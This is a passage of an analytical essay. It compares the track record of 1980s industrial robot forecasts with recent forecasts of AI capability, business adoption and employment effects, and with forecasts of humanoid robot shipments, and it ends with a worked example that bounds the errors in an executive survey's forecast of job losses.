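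Hunt and Hunt had such records. The number of computers in use in the United States grew by about 26 percent a year from 1961 to 1979, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools grew by about 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1981. Starting from 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, those rates give

7,000 × 1.15^8 ≈ 21,000 and 7,000 × 1.26^8 ≈ 44,000

robots in 1990. The actual number was 37,000, inside that range. Even the higher figure is only 20 percent too high, which is closer than any of the six published forecasts.

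Hunt and Hunt pointed out that some people expected robots to grow much faster than computers had, but their own forecast range still required growth of 28 to 39 percent a year. They cited the growth of older technologies to caution against high forecasts but did not use it to make their own.

This comparison benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in 1983 could have chosen other technologies and got a different answer. Hunt and Hunt also thought computers and robots were too different for a close comparison. But a forecaster using this method would at least have had to explain why robots should spread faster than computers, the most successful new machine of the previous twenty years.

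### Forecasts that were too low

Halving every robot forecast, as the boom of the 1980s might suggest, would have improved some forecasts and made others much worse. The American forecasts for 1990 would have improved a great deal, to between 0.7 and 2.1 times the actual number instead of 1.4 to 4.1 times. But the survey of Japanese users, which was about 10 percent too low for 1990, would have been less than half the actual number. The average error of the 11 forecasts of yearly world installations would have risen from 19 to 52 percent.

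Many forecasts were too low. The IFR missed much of China's boom, and Tani's logistic curve leveled off far below the number of robots Japan eventually had. In 2000, UNECE and the IFR forecast fewer than half as many household robots as people owned three years later. Levy and Murnane did not expect computers to learn to drive in traffic.

Whether a forecast was too high or too low often depended on when it was made. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes a similar pattern in the automation debate of the 1950s and 1960s. In good times, writers worried about how people would live with abundance fifty years later, and in slumps they expected an automated nightmare. Robot forecasters also tended to assume that recent trends would continue. Forecasts made during the American boom of 1980 and 1981 were much too high, and the IFR's forecasts in the years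 after the financial crisis were too low. The pattern did not always hold, though. UNECE and the IFR lowered their forecasts after the Asian slump of 1998, but their forecast for installations in 2002 was still 41 percent too high.

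## What the record can and cannot say about forecasts of AI adoption

Most American robot forecasts of the early 1980s were too high, but recent forecasts of what AI models would be able to do have mostly been too low. The robot record therefore doesn't justify halving every AI forecast. It may be a better guide to what happens after a machine becomes capable, when companies adopt it, give it particular tasks and cut jobs.

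### What AI models can do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events), as well as some personal forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
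| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

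Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open math problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months. By contrast, robot sellers' forecasts in 1980 and 1981 were seven to 14 years too early.

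The boldest forecasts were too high, but not by much. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI surpassing human researchers within about two years. Two of its authors checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to 75 percent, which means a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

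METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces one of the most widely used measures of capability, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

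Even people who follow this measure closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to rise from about five hours to 24 by December (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A model released soon afterward reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The lengths of AI time horizons are much less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than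 increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AI models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

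AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, also do less well in ordinary work than on tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI collected on its own agents. They finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their time horizon in that work at roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

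The gap is wider when the work has to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the lengths of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The lengths projected from test scores were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. But robot vision had a similar gap between laboratory and factory in 1977.

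### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent.

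The share on the new question rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent at the beginning of November 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is an increase of about 45 percent. In October 2026 a presidential order made the Bureau change the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The figure fell only slightly, from 24.6 to 24.2 percent.

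Other surveys give very different figures, mostly because they ask different people different things:

- Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9 percent of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The figure covers businesses whose payments pass through Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards, and these may not be typical.
- In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 percent of firms used AI.
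- Nearly nine in ten people who answered a McKinsey survey said their organizations regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

A forecaster who started from one of these figures and checked the result against another could be wrong by a factor of three without misjudging anything about AI. Forecasters who used Japan's wide definition of a robot had the same problem. Even the Census figure is uncertain. According to the National Academies, only about 10 percent of businesses, or about 117,000, answered the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions in the winter of 2025–26. Those businesses may differ from the ones that did not answer.

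All of these figures count a firm once, whether one employee uses AI or everybody does. Mansfield's model of how robots spread also counted companies this way. Measures of how much people use AI are much lower. More than two-thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. According to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), about 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Todd reports that AI helped with 5.7 percent of all work tasks at about that time, which would be roughly 14 percent of the tasks of workers who used it.

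Businesses have forecast their own use of AI well over short periods. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 and that firms expected 22 percent within six months. The average from May to July 2026 was about 21 percent, so the forecast ratio was 1.05. For the increase alone, the measure used for robots already installed, the ratio was about 1.4. The share passed 22 percent in August, a few weeks later than forecast.

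Short-term trends have been less reliable. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart that seemed to show the share of large companies using AI falling from about 14 to 12 percent in two months. On the new survey question, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that used AI then rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 41 percent in October.

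### What has happened to jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, Tabarrok notes, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later, when many more businesses used AI, 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

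Businesses can report only on their own staff, so their answers would miss jobs lost at competitors. The French study of robots found such losses. Payroll records are a better source, but the studies that use them have conflicting results.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Robots had a similar effect in Germany, where factories kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

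The timing makes the cause hard to establish. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies stopped hiring after a boom, which would also have hurt young programmers. The three economists compared workers within the same companies to control for anything that affected a whole company, but this does not rule out a slump that hit junior programmers harder than their colleagues.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Their estimates ruled out an average effect of more than 1 percent in either direction by 2024, and users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time. The two studies may both be right, because a small group of beginners can lose jobs while the average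 barely changes. Neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026.

Todd writes that AI had no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is what most forecasters had expected. But the same forecasters had expected much weaker AI. Since the economy turned out as they expected even though AI was stronger, they probably overestimated how quickly capability turns into economic change. That error offset their underestimate of AI's capability, but the two may not cancel out in future forecasts.

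### How fast AI can spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly however capable it becomes. They distinguish three steps: inventing better models, building useful products, and changing how people and organizations work in order to use those products. The last step moves only as fast as companies reorganize, workers learn and governments write rules. Their example is electricity. Factories gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors, and productivity rose only decades later, when owners had redesigned whole buildings around electric power.

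They also dispute the claim that AI has spread faster than the personal computer. Computers were expensive and people used them for hours, whereas someone who tries a free chatbot once a week counts as an AI user. The 1.5 hours a week that executives report fits this argument well.

People who expect faster change point to three differences from earlier machines:

- The buyer does not have to install anything. OpenAI and Anthropic sold far more in 2026 than superforecasters expected, which would have been difficult if each sale had needed months of engineering.
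- The product improves after the sale. Most robots of the 1980s did the same job until their owners scrapped them, but a company that subscribes to an AI model can switch to a better one within days. Prices also fall quickly. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* cites an OpenAI executive's figure of a 99 percent fall in 18 months, whereas the average price of a robot fell 24 percent between 1991 and 1995.
- AI can do some of the work of deploying itself. In Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*, the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

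The third difference matters most, because installation was a large part of what held robots back, but there is little evidence for it outside software. The strongest evidence that AI speeds up its own progress comes from inside an AI company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by forecasters who are among the most confident of rapid change, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

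Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers sometime in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still hold if research sped up, because it concerns what happens after a model is finished. The underlying disagreement is whether a more capable machine requires less reorganization around it.

The robot record suggests that it needs somewhat less. Cameras replaced some of the costly equipment that held parts in place for robots that could not see, but this took decades. AI models are improving much faster than robots did, but better sensors did not speed up the decisions of managers who wanted their money back within three years.

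### Which obstacles carry over

The cost of the machine, the cost of fitting it into a factory, and dependence on the car industry kept early robot sales low or made them unstable. These factors apply unevenly to the AI products that companies can buy now.

| Obstacle for robots | AI in office software | AI agents | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the machine | Very low | No machine to buy, but heavy use is expensive | About $30,000 on average |
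| Fitting it into the workplace | Easy for one person, harder across a company | Needs access to company systems and people to check the work | Needs training for each job and safety measures |
| Dependence on one industry | Weak | Software development leads | Research, entertainment and data collection |

Office software shares the fewest of these obstacles, as the Census figures by company size show. In early fall 2026, 23 percent of businesses with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than those with five to 19. The share among companies with at least 250 employees was 41 percent, less than twice that of the smallest businesses. By contrast, small Japanese firms had between a tenth and a fifth as many robots per worker as large ones. The comparison is loose, because the robot figure measures how heavily firms used robots and the AI figure measures only whether businesses used AI.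 But it fits the idea that small firms could not spread the fixed costs of a robot.

The adoption of AI agents looks more like that of robots. Forty percent of McKinsey's respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were deploying agents widely, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, many times an engineer's daily pay.

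Software development may also suit agents in the way spot welding suited robots. Assembly lines made up for the welding robots' lack of sight, and tests can catch many of the errors that agents make in code. Robot sales stalled when car makers had automated most of their welding but could not yet automate assembly. Adoption of agents could stall in the same way if work that is hard to check takes much longer to automate. So far, AI use is spread more evenly across industries than robots were. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of information businesses and 34 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI in May 2026, against 20 percent of all businesses. But those figures count firms, and one industry could still account for most of the spending.

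### Three-quarters of a million humanoid robots

Humanoid robots, machines with arms and a roughly human shape, are the closest modern equivalent of the robots of 1980. The market research firm IDC forecasts that makers will ship more than 750,000 of them in 2030. It recently raised the figure by about half, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), a Chinese news report. IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and valued them at about $740 million. Unit sales grew faster than revenue, so the average price fell by about a fifth. China accounted for 77.9% of first-half shipments, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

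Other firms reported different totals. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 and 22,000 for the same six months, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Forecasters disagree on the starting number, as they did for American robots in 1982.

Few of these humanoid robots do ordinary work. IDC found that 69 percent went to research and education, performances, and government centers that collect training data. Another firm, Counterpoint, found that 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). That is about 4,000 robots in half a year, while factories were installing about 300,000 conventional robots every six months. Cheap teaching robots similarly inflated the growth of American robot production in 1982.

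If makers ship as many humanoids in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the year's total will be about 50,000. Annual shipments would then have to grow by 97 percent a year for four years to reach 750,000 by 2030. Engelberger's forecast for 1990, one of the two highest, required the number of robots in use to grow by 47 percent a year.

The robot record gives two very different corrections:

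- World forecasts of industrial robot installations three or four years ahead were between 0.64 and 1.41 times the actual number. Errors of that size would put humanoid shipments in 2030 between about 530,000 and 1.2 million.
- Forecasts of American robot sales in 1990, made when the market was as young as the humanoid market is now, were at least four times too high in Aron's case and at least eight times in Engelberger's. Errors of that size would mean fewer than 190,000 or 94,000 humanoids.

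The second correction fits the stage of the market better, although Aron and Engelberger were forecasting nine or ten years ahead and IDC is forecasting four. Meanwhile, forecasts for the next year or two may well be too low. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of humanoid robot shipments in China in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. American robot makers' forecasts were also too low for 1984, then too high for 1986 and 1988.

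### A worked example

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, published in February 2026, executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over three years, or by about early 2029. In an economy with 160 million workers, like that of the United States, that would be about 1.1 million jobs. The forecast depends on four things:

1. **Capability:** whether AI can do the tasks that the executives have in mind by then.
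2. **Adoption:** how many people use it, and for how many hours.
3. **Task coverage:** how much of that use goes to work that AI takes over, instead of work where it only helps.
4. **Displacement:** how many jobs disappear for a given amount of work taken over.

If the forecast is the product of these four quantities, its forecast ratio is the product of their four ratios, so there is no need to know what the executives assumed about each quantity. The table gives a range for each ratio, based on the robot record.

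| Part of the forecast | Evidence from robots | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Dates for sensors were about right or about two years early | 1.0–1.7 |
| Adoption | Forecasts of robot numbers, from the IFR's lowest to the highest American one for 1990 | 0.64–4.1 |
| Task coverage | A 1982 panel gave car makers half their real share of robots; General Motors planned 2.6 times the assembly share of Japanese car makers | 0.5–2.6 |
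| Displacement | Hunt and Hunt assumed two jobs per robot, and other estimates run from 1.8 to three | 0.67–1.1 |

The 1.7 for capability is a delay expressed as a ratio. If progress that should take three years takes five at a steady pace, only three-fifths of it will have happened after three years, and 5/3 is about 1.7.

If the forecast is too high on every part, the combined ratio is 1.7 × 4.1 × 2.6 × 1.1, or about 20, and employment would fall by about 0.035 percent, or 56,000 jobs. If the forecast is exactly right on capability and too low on every other part, the ratio is 1.0 × 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.21, and employment would fall by 3.3 percent, or 5.2 million jobs. The larger job loss is more than 90 times the smaller one.

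The four errors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they were independent, the usual rule for combining errors (adding the squares of their widths on a logarithmic scale) would narrow the range to between 0.09 and 1.2 percent, or about 150,000 to 2 million jobs. But the robot errors were not independent. When car makers cut their spending after 1985, robot sales fell and General Motors' plan for assembly robots failed too. The range should therefore be somewhere between the narrow one and the wide one. It has no stated probability because it comes from a handful of cases.

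Even the wide range counts only the jobs that AI takes over, without subtracting any new ones. In Germany, the net effect of robots on total employment was about zero. Employees in the same firms expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The method can't represent that view because it estimates job losses by multiplying four positive numbers, which never yields a gain.

The comparison with robots may also mislead in the other direction, because the few AI forecasts that can be checked so far were too low or close to right. Forecasters expected AI to help with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent, a ratio of forecast to outcome of 0.7. Firms' forecast of their own use had a ratio of 1.05. Using 0.7 to 1.05 for adoption, and assuming that capability arrives on time, gives a fall in employment of between 0.23 and 3 percent. The lower limit is more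 than six times as high as before, and the upper limit hardly changes. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which work AI takes over and how many jobs are lost as a result, and AI's own record so far provides little evidence on either.

However, that record covers less than two years of rapid growth. Hunt and Hunt's robot forecast also looked too low at the end of 1986, but four years later it proved too high.
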